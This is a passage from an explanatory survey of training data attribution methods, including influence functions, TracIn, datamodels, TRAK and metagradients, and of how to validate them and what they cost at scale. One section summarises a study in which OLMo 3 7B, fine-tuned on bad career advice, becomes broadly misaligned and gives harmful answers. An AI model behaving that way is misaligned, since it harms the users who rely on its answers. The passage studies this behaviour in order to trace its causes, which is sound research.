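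EK-FAC avoids the repetition by using an approximation of the Hessian that is easy to invert. It treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. But the gradient for each weight is the product of an input to the layer and a gradient at one of its outputs. EK-FAC therefore uses two matrices of a million entries each, one recording how the inputs vary together and the other how the output gradients vary together. It combines them as if the inputs were independent of the output gradients.

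This assumption is only roughly true, so EK-FAC improves the curvature estimate by measuring the average squared gradient along each of the main directions implied by the two matrices. It then divides the query's gradient in each direction by that direction's estimate plus λ. The investigator fits the approximation once and can reuse it for any number of queries.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, so their scores leave out the attention layers, which combine information from different words. EK-FAC's simplifications also introduce error that extra computing can't remove. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) address this in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* by using EK-FAC to speed up the repeated calculation, which then needs only hundreds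 of rounds.

Kreer and colleagues do not use the Hessian. They move the parameters randomly around their trained values and record whether the losses on z and q rise and fall together. If they do, giving z more weight should lower the loss on q. Their method requires no fitting beforehand, so it takes less compute than EK-FAC for a few queries but more for many.

### Gradient similarity and TracIn

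The simplest method ignores the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. A large positive product means a training step on z would also lower the loss on q. The method needs only the finished model and one gradient per example, but it can rank examples differently from the influence function. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 4 and 0.5, and the query's gradient is (1, 1).

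| Training gradient | Gradient product | Cosine similarity | Product with inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (2, 0) | 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2 |

A scores higher on the plain dot product because its gradient is longer. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the gradients, which gives A and B equal scores. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) recommends this kind of scaling because a few outliers have such large gradients that the dot product overestimates their influence. With the inverse Hessian, B scores higher, because the other training examples do little to constrain the model's parameters in the direction of B's gradient.

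Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, apply the same idea to the whole course of training. In the ideal version of their method, TracIn, the investigator measures the loss on the query before and after every training step that uses z, and adds up the reductions. The scores of all the training examples then sum to the total fall in the query's loss. But this would mean choosing the query before training begins. The practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers save as training goes on:

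TracIn(z, q) = Σ η ∇L(z)·∇L(q), summed over the checkpoints

Here η is the size of the training steps. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the parameters over time, while the other methods it covers define influence by a change to the training set. For example, suppose the four-number model starts training at θ = 0 with steps of size 0.1, and the developer saves checkpoints at θ = 1, 3 and 4. For the training number 10 and a query of 3, the gradient products are 18, 0 and −6, so the TracIn score is 0.1 × (18 + 0 − 6) = 1.2.

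By TracIn's measure the 10 helped, because early in training it pulled the parameter up towards 3. But leaving it out doesn't change the loss on this query, though the influence function predicts that it would lower the loss. The results differ because TracIn measures progress since the start of training.

TracIn has an advantage when the data contains duplicates. Leave-one-out retraining could score each of the five Ostrey Bridge pages near zero, while TracIn would attribute some of the model's error to each page.

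TracIn is also good at finding mislabelled data. Pruthi and colleagues changed a tenth of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and ranked the pictures by how much each one influenced the model's loss on that same picture. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half for the influence function. To save computation, both methods used only the network's last layer.

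The choice of checkpoints affects the result. In the same experiment, an early checkpoint revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one revealed more mislabelled trucks, probably because the model learned the categories at different times. Pruthi and colleagues suggest using checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling steadily, because gradients become tiny once training has finished.

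### A model that generates pictures

*Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders* (Kong and Chaudhuri, 2021) adapted TracIn to a generative model, the variational autoencoder. This model compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, with some randomness, and then tries to rebuild the picture from the list. It can generate new pictures by starting from random lists. There are no labels to predict, so the researchers measured which training pictures reduced the model's loss on a given picture. Because of the randomness, they averaged the gradients over several attempts. They also tried Koh and Liang's method, but it was inaccurate for this model.

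As a check, the researchers tested whether each of the first 128 training pictures in each dataset was its own strongest proponent. At least 99% of the handwritten digits were, compared with only about 60% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. When the researchers trained a separate model on each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, the average rose to 99.8%. They suspect that the single model had not learned the full dataset well enough. This suggests that the scores are less reliable when the model is poor.

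For other pictures, the strongest proponents were sometimes similar pictures from the same category and sometimes just pictures with large pixel values. A critic who wants to explain a generated picture should therefore check whether the same few training pictures also rank highest for unrelated queries.

### Datamodels and TRAK

Another approach is to estimate each example's effect from many training runs. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) train models on random subsets of the data, usually half of it, and record each model's output on the query. For a classifier, they use the score of the correct category minus that of the highest wrong one, because it also shows how confident the model was. They then fit a linear regression that predicts this output from which examples were in the subset. Each example's weight in the regression is its attribution score, and a penalty drives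 most weights to zero.

The four numbers have six subsets of two. The parameter averages 6 across the three subsets that contain the 10, and 2 across the three that don't. This gap of 4 is twice the leave-one-out effect, because each number makes up half of a pair but only a quarter of the full set. Scores from small subsets therefore don't directly measure the effect of removing an example from the full set.

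Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models, each on half of CIFAR-10. Each model took 17 seconds to train on one processor, which adds up to about 59 days, although several processors can share the work. They used the same models for every query. For half of the test pictures, they could make models give a wrong answer by leaving out fewer than 200 well-chosen training pictures, or 0.4% of the data.

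A datamodel describes the average behaviour of models trained in a certain way, so it may not explain a puzzling output that came from chance events in one training run.

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to get similar results from far fewer models. It replaces the trained network with a linear approximation in which each example's gradient serves as its input data. It then compresses the gradients and applies a known formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression. The formula gives little weight to training examples that the model classifies correctly with near certainty.

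TRAK repeats this for several models trained on different random subsets and averages the results. It then moves all scores towards zero by a fixed amount, so that the smallest become zero. In Park and colleagues' tests, TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as datamodels did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Data Shapley

Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a model's performance among its training examples. If you add the examples to the training set one at a time and retrain after each, you can measure how much each one improves performance. An example's Shapley value is the average of that improvement over all possible orders of adding the examples.

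In the Ostrey Bridge case, the five pages together raised the probability of the wrong answer by 0.50. If a single copy teaches the model the error, only the first page added changes the probability. Each page comes first in a fifth of the possible orders, so each has a value of 0.10. The values add up to the full effect, which makes the method attractive for deciding how to pay people who supply data.

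Kong and Chaudhuri note that such scores usually concern a model's overall performance, such as its accuracy. An investigator could apply the same rule to one output, as in the bridge example, but this takes too much computation for all but small models. There are too many orders to try them all, and Park and colleagues write that even estimates from random samples require training thousands of models.

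### Differentiating through training

The remaining methods follow the effect of an example's weight through every training step. Suppose the four-number model starts at θ = 0 and takes two steps, each covering half the distance to the mean, moving it to 2 and then to 3. Giving the 10 slightly more weight would lengthen the first step by 1.25 per unit of added weight. The second step closes half of any gap, so it would halve that effect to 0.625, but the extra weight would also add 1 directly at this step. Researchers call the total, 1.625, a metagradient.

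Removing the 10 lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted parameter is 3 − 1.625 = 1.375. Repeating both training steps without the 10, with the other weights unchanged, gives 1.22. The prediction is still a first-order estimate, but it doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum.

*GUILD* (2026), which uses metagradients to find which demonstrations improve a robot's performance, explains that the obvious way to calculate a metagradient is to save the model after every training step and work backwards through the copies. Large models take so many steps that this requires too much memory. Engstrom and colleagues solved the problem with an algorithm called REPLAY, and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports results for models with up to 2 billion parameters. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), calculating a metagradient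 with REPLAY takes about as much compute as training the model.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, uses metagradients for attribution. One metagradient gives a score for every training example, and adding up the scores of any group of examples predicts the effect of removing that group. *MAGIC* (2025) explains that the predictions are for one particular training run, with its random choices held fixed, so the method suits explaining an output of one specific model. But each new query needs another pass forwards and backwards through training. The training process must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and developers may have to modify it so that it does.

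SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an approximation that requires less computation because it doesn't retrace every training step. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each one. Wang and colleagues use EK-FAC to estimate the curvature. Zhu and Cangelosi consider SOURCE more accurate than ordinary influence functions when a model has gone through several stages of training, as chatbots have.

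### Choosing a method

The right method depends on the number of queries, whether the investigator can retrain the model, and what the developer saved from training.

| Method | What it needs | What the score estimates | Main cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Training data and the means to retrain | Actual effect of removing one example | At least one training run per example | Testing a few suspects in a small model |
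| Influence function | Training data and finished model | Effect of removing one example, if the model changes little | One calculation with the inverse Hessian per query, one gradient per example | Small models trained to a minimum |
| EK-FAC | As above | As above, with approximate curvature | One fit, then one gradient per example | Many queries on a larger network |
| Gradient similarity | Training data and finished model | Whether a further training step on the example would help with the query | One gradient per example | A quick first ranking |
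| TracIn | Training data and several checkpoints | How much the example lowered the query's loss during training | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | Mislabelled or duplicated examples |
| Datamodels | Training data and the means to retrain | Average effect of including the example in a random subset | Up to hundreds of thousands of training runs | Many queries on a small, fast model |
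| TRAK | Training data and a few models trained on subsets | Effect of an example, averaged over several models | A few training runs, plus gradients | Larger models, when datamodels cost too much |
| Data Shapley | Training data and the means to retrain | The example's share of the total performance | Thousands of training runs or more | Valuing or paying for data |
| SOURCE | Training data and checkpoints from each segment | Effect of removing an example, allowing for the course of training | Curvature estimates for each segment, plus gradients | Unfinished or multi-stage training |
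| MAGIC | A smooth training run that the investigator can repeat exactly | Effect of removing examples from that run | A forward and backward pass through training per query | A few important outputs of one model |

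## How to check that the examples singled out really mattered

An attribution method produces a ranking whether or not it works. Reading the top examples is a poor check, because someone who knows they scored highly will usually find something in them that fits the output. It is better to compare the scores with what happens when a model is trained without those examples, or with a property the investigator has deliberately added to or removed from the data.

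### Removing the examples and retraining

The most direct test is to remove the top-scoring examples, say the top 20%, and train a new model on the rest. If the scores are right, the behaviour should weaken. But it might also weaken because the new model had less data, so the investigator trains other models with a random 20% removed for comparison. Training another set without the lowest-scoring 20% shows whether the low scores are informative too. Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

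Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ran this test on OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. They trained it further on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too (called emergent misalignment). They then asked it 44 questions, on subjects from a grease fire to what it would do as ruler of the world, and collected ten answers to each. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 9, and anything below 3 counted as misaligned. Fewer than 5% of the original model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 45% after the training on bad advice.

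The researchers scored the training examples with two methods, EK-FAC and gradient similarity. Their query contrasted the model's misaligned answers with its aligned answers to the same questions, so that features common to both, such as being in English, would cancel out. For each way of removing data, they trained 12 models, one for each combination of four sets of starting parameters and three orderings of the examples. For comparison, they also tried choosing which examples to remove with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

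| 20% of examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | Barely changed |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

A fall from 45% to 40% would mean little without the random removal, which shows that losing a fifth of the data has almost no effect by itself. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps the same hardly changed the results either. In a further test with equal amounts of good and bad advice, WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly and EK-FAC did clearly worse, yet removing the examples EK-FAC chose reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those WildGuard chose. How harmful an example looks is therefore an imperfect guide to how much harm it does in training.

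Still, the fall was small. The other 80% of the advice was enough to produce most of the misalignment, and a random 5% of the examples produced slightly more than the full set did. Removing some of the data is a weak test when it is this redundant, so Paulo and colleagues also trained models on selected examples alone. The rate of misaligned answers ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% they selected. They then sorted the examples by influence, split them into tenths and trained on each tenth. The rate was about 20 points below the random baseline for the least influential tenth and about 20 points above it for the most influential. It generally rose with influence across the whole range, though not at every step, so the scores were informative about ordinary examples as well as extreme ones.

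Part of the difference may come from how well the examples teach bad advice in general. Models trained on the least influential 20% also gave bad career advice less often, just under 80% of the time instead of about 95%.

The researchers built their query from the same questions they used to measure misalignment, which might have made the results look better than they were. To check this, they built the query from half the questions and measured misalignment on all of them. The results were much the same.

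The most influential examples tend to be blatantly wrong. One tells a digital strategist to avoid courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. Paulo and colleagues tested whether blatant, confident wrongness makes an example influential by having a language model rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence and other qualities. Those two ratings correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by the ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence did. They say they have found no convincing explanation of why these examples matter most.

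The rankings transferred only partly between models. All the Qwen and Llama models tested also became misaligned, but their scores were generally less effective than OLMo's own for filtering OLMo's data. On a similar set of bad advice about cars, rankings from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6. On career and educational advice, some pairs of models correlated negatively. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A ranking computed on one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both trained on the same examples and show the same behaviour.

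### When removal fails but another change works

In *IF-GUIDE*, the work on toxic text described earlier, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran a removal test that showed that a ranking of documents by influence was not good enough. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on a billion tokens of web text. For the query, they averaged the gradients of many toxic sentences from a standard benchmark, because a single sentence would have been too narrow. They then removed between 1% and 50% of the documents, starting with those ranked most influential, and retrained from scratch each time.

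Removing a tenth of the documents barely helped. Removing half helped more, but the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 21%, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell by 13%. Some of this damage may come from having half as much text, and removing a random half instead would show how much.

Because the scores for whole documents had mixed abuse with ordinary words, the team then scored each token separately and subtracted its influence on harmless text:

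score of a token = (average toxic gradient − average harmless gradient)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(token)

Matlin and colleagues selected tokens from the top 1% of these scores, prioritizing documents with many such tokens, and added the tokens next to them, up to 2% of the corpus. During training, they penalized the model for giving these tokens a high probability. They report that this reduced toxicity four- to tenfold.

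This is a much better way to make a model less toxic, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the toxicity. The penalty teaches the model to avoid the selected tokens, and a model that has learned to avoid abusive words will be less toxic even if those tokens had little effect on the original. The result therefore doesn't show what the model would have been like without them. Coalson and colleagues chose a penalty because they thought removal was insufficient, since a model can still learn from the toxic text that remains. Better scores and a stronger intervention both contributed to the tenfold fall.

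### The linear datamodeling score

A removal test examines one group of examples at a time. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK, measures how well an attribution method predicts the results of many different changes to the data. The investigator trains models on random subsets of the training set, often half of it, and records each model's output on a query. For each subset, the investigator also adds up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two:

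LDS = Spearman correlation of [outputs after retraining] with [sums of scores]

It is 1 if the sums put the subsets in exactly the right order, about 0 if they are no better than chance, and −1 if they reverse the order.

The four-number model makes this easy to calculate. Its training numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and training on all of them gives a parameter of 4. For a query of 3, the influence formula gives the four numbers scores of −3, −2, −1 and 6, where a positive score means that the number raises the loss. There are six ways to train on two of them:

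| Training numbers | Sum of scores | Loss on the query after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −5 | 1.125 |
| 1 and 3 | −4 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −3 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 10 | 3 | 3.125 |
| 2 and 10 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 and 10 | 5 | 6.125 |

The scores correctly predict that every pair with the 10 does worse than every pair without it. But they put the first three pairs in reverse order, because the formula treats any decrease in the parameter as an improvement, even below 3. The LDS is 0.77. For a query of 1, the scores get the whole order right and the LDS is 1. Investigators usually report the average over many queries, as Zhu and Cangelosi explain, and that average can be good even when the scores are poor for the one output a critic cares about.

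The LDS also doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. For the query of 1, the influence function has a perfect LDS even though it predicted that removing the 10 would lower the loss to 0, when the true figure was 0.5. A critic who claims that certain pages account for *most* of an error needs evidence about the size of the pages' effects as well as their order.

Calculating an LDS takes many training runs. The benchmark in *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, uses 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), which introduced SOURCE, describes a test with 100 subsets and several training runs on each. But the same models can be reused for any number of queries, which makes the LDS practical for comparing methods on small models.

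The groups a critic wants to remove, such as every page from one website, are not much like random subsets. Ilyas and colleagues therefore tested datamodels first on new random subsets and then on deliberately chosen ones, and the datamodels worked well on both.

Adding up scores also assumes that each example has the same effect whatever else is in the data. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) warns that the sums can rank subsets wrongly when this assumption fails. Suppose two copies of one page say the Ostrey Bridge opened in the year of a great flood, two copies of another page wrongly date the flood to 1931, and a model gives the wrong year for the bridge only if it has seen both pages. All four documents play the same part and get the same score, so every pair has the same sum. But only four of the six possible pairs, those with one copy of each page, produce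 the error.

### Planting or withholding a known property

An investigator who already knows which examples taught the model something can check the method's answers without retraining. One approach is to plant a fault and see whether the method finds it, as Koh and Liang did with the child patients and Pruthi and colleagues did with wrong labels. But a planted fault may be unusually easy to find. A wrong label tends to give an example a large gradient, and the real cause of a puzzling output may not have one.

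Sindlinger and colleagues withheld natural examples instead. They trained models of the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they filtered out the sentences that contained it and trained a second model on the rest. They then tested both models on pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". If only the model trained on all the data gave the correct sentence a higher probability, it had presumably learned the difference from the withheld sentences. A good attribution method should then rank those sentences near the top for that pair.

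The table gives the results for the largest models. Guessing would be 50% accurate. The last three columns show what share of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern. TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, estimates curvature from compressed gradients. K-FAC is EK-FAC without its final correction.

| Pattern | Accuracy with the sentences | Accuracy without them | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
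|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns, which suggests that a good estimate of curvature is worth the effort. But seven of its ten top sentences for "himself" did not contain a reflexive pronoun. Many were still relevant, because a model also learns that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns from sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee".

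Retraining a model without certain examples can show whether they mattered, even if their influence was indirect. In a study cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai and colleagues (2026) removed influential sentences that did not contain the pattern in question. Across 15 patterns, this lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. A critic who dismissed such sentences because they don't resemble the output would miss part of the explanation.

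The rankings in the table use each training sentence's influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. For "himself" and "anymore", ranking by the correct sentence alone worked much worse. So in the bridge case, it is better to rank pages by their influence on "1931" minus their influence on "1934". Otherwise the top of the list may fill with pages that merely taught the model to answer questions about bridges with a year.

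The exact figures warrant caution, partly because Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once. In their smallest model, withholding the sentences with "himself" and similar words *raised* accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%, which may be noise. The filters also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample for the "Which girls ran?" pattern, the filter found 62% of the sentences that had the pattern, and only 62% of the sentences it selected had it.

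### Facts and keyword search

Facts proved harder to trace than grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. The two names in each fact appeared together in at least ten sentences. The model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first for three different wordings. For each fact it knew, the researchers removed every sentence they could find with both names, and sentences with just one of the names unless that name was very common. They then trained a new model.

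The original model got 659 of the facts right, and the new one still got 398 of those right. The filter may have missed some sentences, and a model can sometimes pick the right answer because it is a common one. Still, the result suggests that finding a page that states a fact does not prove that the model needed that page to get the fact right. The new model also got 158 facts right that the original had got wrong. The researchers think that removing names sometimes helped by eliminating rival answers. If answers can change for reasons like this, some of the 261 facts that only the original model got right may not have depended on the removed sentences.

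For those 261 facts, at most 26% of the top ten sentences contained both names. With K-FAC, most of the top sentences mentioned only one name, for example Paris but not France. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these results to their decision to scale all gradients to the same length, a common remedy for outliers that also gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

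Keyword search is often better than gradient-based methods at finding sentences that state a fact. The usual method, BM25, ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. It beat the gradient-based method in Chang and colleagues' comparison, and Sindlinger and colleagues cite two more studies that support this finding. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) trained a model on facts it had not been trained on before, and BM25 found the sentences responsible better than either TracIn or embeddings did.

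Defenders of influence methods reply that these methods are meant to find whatever changed the model, not sentences that state a fact. What changed the model may be text that made a name or a type of answer more familiar. Chang and colleagues' own results support this, since the passages their method found affected the model more than BM25's did. The 398 facts that survived in the Wikipedia experiment also fit the reply, because the sentences stating them were apparently not essential. The reply is less convincing against Akyürek and colleagues' result, because their model had learned the facts from known sentences, which a method that measures causes should have found.

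In Sindlinger and colleagues' own test, BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts, mainly because of how they ranked the sentences. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels out the word "Paris", so BM25 searches for "France" alone. BM25 improved substantially when they used only the correct sentence. It also found sentences with "himself" and similar words 100% of the time, because the researchers' filter had selected those sentences by looking for the same words.

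A critic who wants to know whether the corpus says that the bridge opened in 1931 should therefore start with keyword search.

### Why influence scores and retraining disagree

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates for image classifiers were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and very imprecise on ImageNet. Their quality also depended on the choice of query and on training settings. Grosse and colleagues list three later studies that also found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues went back over the experiments to look for the cause, starting with models simple enough to meet the formula's assumptions.

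Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts. Three of them accounted for most of it:

- Retraining starts from random parameters and may arrive at a different solution, while the formula describes a small move away from the finished parameters.
- Damping keeps the predicted parameters close to the finished ones, and retraining has no such restriction.
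- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. If the investigator removes an example and continues training from there, much of the change comes from the extra training.

The other two parts, the straight-line approximation and the error in estimating the inverse Hessian, were at least ten times smaller for most of the networks in the study. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate fairly accurately how the finished model would respond to a small adjustment, rather than how a retrained model would behave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also states that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents this reinterpretation as a classical way to fix it.

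The adjusted-model question is often good enough for finding mislabelled data, but it is a poor substitute for the retraining question when someone claims that a model would never have made an error without a certain page. A high score shows that the finished model's answer is sensitive to how well the model fits that page. The retraining question is whether a model that had never seen the page would have learned the same error from other sources.

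Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, put more of the blame on chance. In their view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". A rough calculation shows how serious the noise can be. Suppose an output varies between training runs with a standard deviation of s, and removing an example changes its average by d. For d to be twice its standard error, the investigator needs about

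n = 8 (s/d)²

runs with the example and as many without it. If the probability of "1931" has a standard deviation of 0.05, then detecting a change of 0.05 takes eight runs on each side, and detecting a change of 0.001 takes 20,000. One example in a large dataset can easily have an effect that small. A study that retrains only a few times per example is then comparing the scores mostly with noise, and would find a low correlation even if the scores were perfect.

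More training runs should bring the scores closer to the retraining results if noise is the main problem, but not if the scores measure something else. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that common methods can predict the spread of results from leave-one-out retraining well. They also prove that, under certain conditions, following an example's effect through every training step gives nearly the same answer as the influence function once training has gone on long enough. In a small test on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two reached about 90%. This strengthens the case for the influence function, but large language models seldom train for that long, so Bae and colleagues' objection still applies to them.

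Averages can also hide an effect. In one experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing a certain example barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. The LDS compares averages, so it would miss this, and the researchers propose versions that compare the whole spread of results. This matters to a critic investigating one odd output. A page that raises the chance of a bizarre answer from almost nothing to one run in twenty hardly affects the average, but it may well be why this particular model gave that answer.

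Scores for single examples can also miss the effect of a group, as with the tourist board's page and its four copies. More runs or a better estimate of the Hessian would not solve this. In the bad-advice experiment, removing any one example would have changed little because thousands of others had much the same effect, but together the examples made almost half of the model's answers misaligned. Paulo and colleagues note that their scores can't show how different kinds of examples interact. An investigator who suspects a group of pages should remove them all at once, along with any paraphrases.

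## Why tracing influence becomes impractical for large models

The experiment on bad career advice involved 5,900 training examples, whereas a large language model learns from billions of documents. The amount of computing needed to score them all is easiest to work out for a fully open model, one whose developer releases the training data as well as the parameters. In March 2025, the non-profit research institute Ai2 released one such model, OLMo 2 32B, which has 32 billion parameters.

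### The cost for OLMo 2 32B

*OLMoTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for searching OLMo 2 32B's training data, counts 3.16 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Leave-one-out retraining would need a separate training run for each document. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) reports that the model trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, including some repetition, using 1,280 Nvidia H100 processors that each handled a little over 1,800 tokens a second. At that speed one run takes about 30 days, so 3.16 billion runs on the same machines would take about 260 million years.

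Influence functions replace each of these runs with a gradient. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) measures the storage and computing time this takes for OLMo 2 32B. One gradient takes up 62.4 gigabytes, at two bytes for each of 31 billion parameters. The paper's method compresses it to 115.6 kilobytes. Calculating and compressing one gradient takes 0.247 seconds on a single Nvidia B200 processor. The table multiplies these figures by the number of documents.

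| Task | One document | All 3.16 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without it, on 1,280 H100s | 30 days | 260 million years |
| Storing the full gradient | 62.4 gigabytes | 197 exabytes |
| Storing the compressed gradient | 115.6 kilobytes | 366 terabytes |
| Calculating and compressing the gradient, on one B200 | 0.247 seconds | 25 years |
| A person reading it | 10 seconds | 1,000 years |

Storing the full gradients would take about ten million 20-terabyte hard drives, while the compressed ones would fit on 19. The 25-year estimate is probably too low, because Heo and colleagues timed the method on conversations of about 500 tokens from a fine-tuning dataset. The average document in OLMo's training set is almost three times as long, so the true figure may be closer to 70 years. The reading estimate is also optimistic, since ten seconds is only long enough to skim a page and the estimate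 assumes the reader never sleeps.

But processors can share the work, and 1,280 B200s would finish it in one to three weeks. A large developer could therefore afford this, though an outside critic with one processor could not. Matlin and colleagues argue that the cost of attribution should be justified by comparison with other methods given the same budget, and that what attribution can add is an explanation.

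Stored gradients can be reused for every later query. Without them, any query added later requires another pass through the corpus. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) note in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking all the pretraining data for one query takes about as much computing as pretraining. They had enough computing power for only one pass through a small part of the data, so they had to choose all their queries beforehand, and memory limited them to about 80.

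### What compression loses

Most compression methods use projection, which replaces a long list of numbers with a much shorter one while roughly preserving the dot products between lists. Chang and colleagues used a random projection to reduce each gradient to 65,536 numbers. This let them score all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) in the training set of an 8-billion-parameter model. OLMo's training set has almost 30 times as many tokens.

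Heo and colleagues choose the directions of the projection rather than drawing them at random. For each of the model's 448 weight matrices, they first use EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation of the Hessian, to get 262,144 candidate directions. They then find the 2,048 combinations of these directions along which the gradients of about 10,000 sample conversations vary most, after correcting for curvature.

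Finally, it quantises the 2,048 numbers (stores them less precisely) by keeping only their signs and their average size. For example, the numbers 3, −1, 2 and −2 become +, −, + and −, with an average size of 2. If the query's numbers are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the exact dot product is 7, but the compressed version gives 2 × (2 − 1 + 1) = 4. Despite errors like this, one-bit storage gave rankings about as good as 16-bit storage with the same number of directions. It also takes up much less space, so the method can keep more directions.

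Any part of a gradient outside the chosen directions is lost. Heo and colleagues prove that their ideal choice of directions minimises the error averaged over the training examples. This is sensible for a general-purpose store, but a page about an obscure bridge may affect the model in a way that few other documents do. If so, the part of its gradient that matters most for the query could be discarded.

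The researchers could check their scores against retraining only for GPT-2, which is much smaller than OLMo 2 32B. With 384 kilobytes per example, the scores predicted the retraining results almost as well as uncompressed K-FAC did with 162 megabytes. For OLMo 2 32B, the researchers checked only whether the compressed scores agreed with uncompressed EK-FAC scores. On GPT-2, such agreement correlated strongly with success at predicting retraining, but a faithful compression would also reproduce any errors EK-FAC makes on a large model.

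The check on OLMo also ranked only 1,000 examples for each query. Picking the top 20 out of 3.16 billion is much harder, because a small error can place a huge number of irrelevant documents above the relevant ones. Chang and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested how well TRAK traces facts. Their score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that stated the fact, so a perfect score is 1. TRAK scored 0.401 when each query came with 300 distracting sentences, but 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to how TRAK calculates and scales gradients, which their own method changes. Still, good results on a short list of candidates are weak evidence that a method will work on a whole corpus.

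### Recording gradients during training

Training already calculates gradients, then discards them. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes a tool that compresses and saves each example's gradient during training, along with the statistics needed to estimate curvature. The tool added 2.6% to the training time of a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 10.7% for the best version of LogIX, a rival tool. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. An 11.3% increase would add about 3.4 days to OLMo's 30 days of training.

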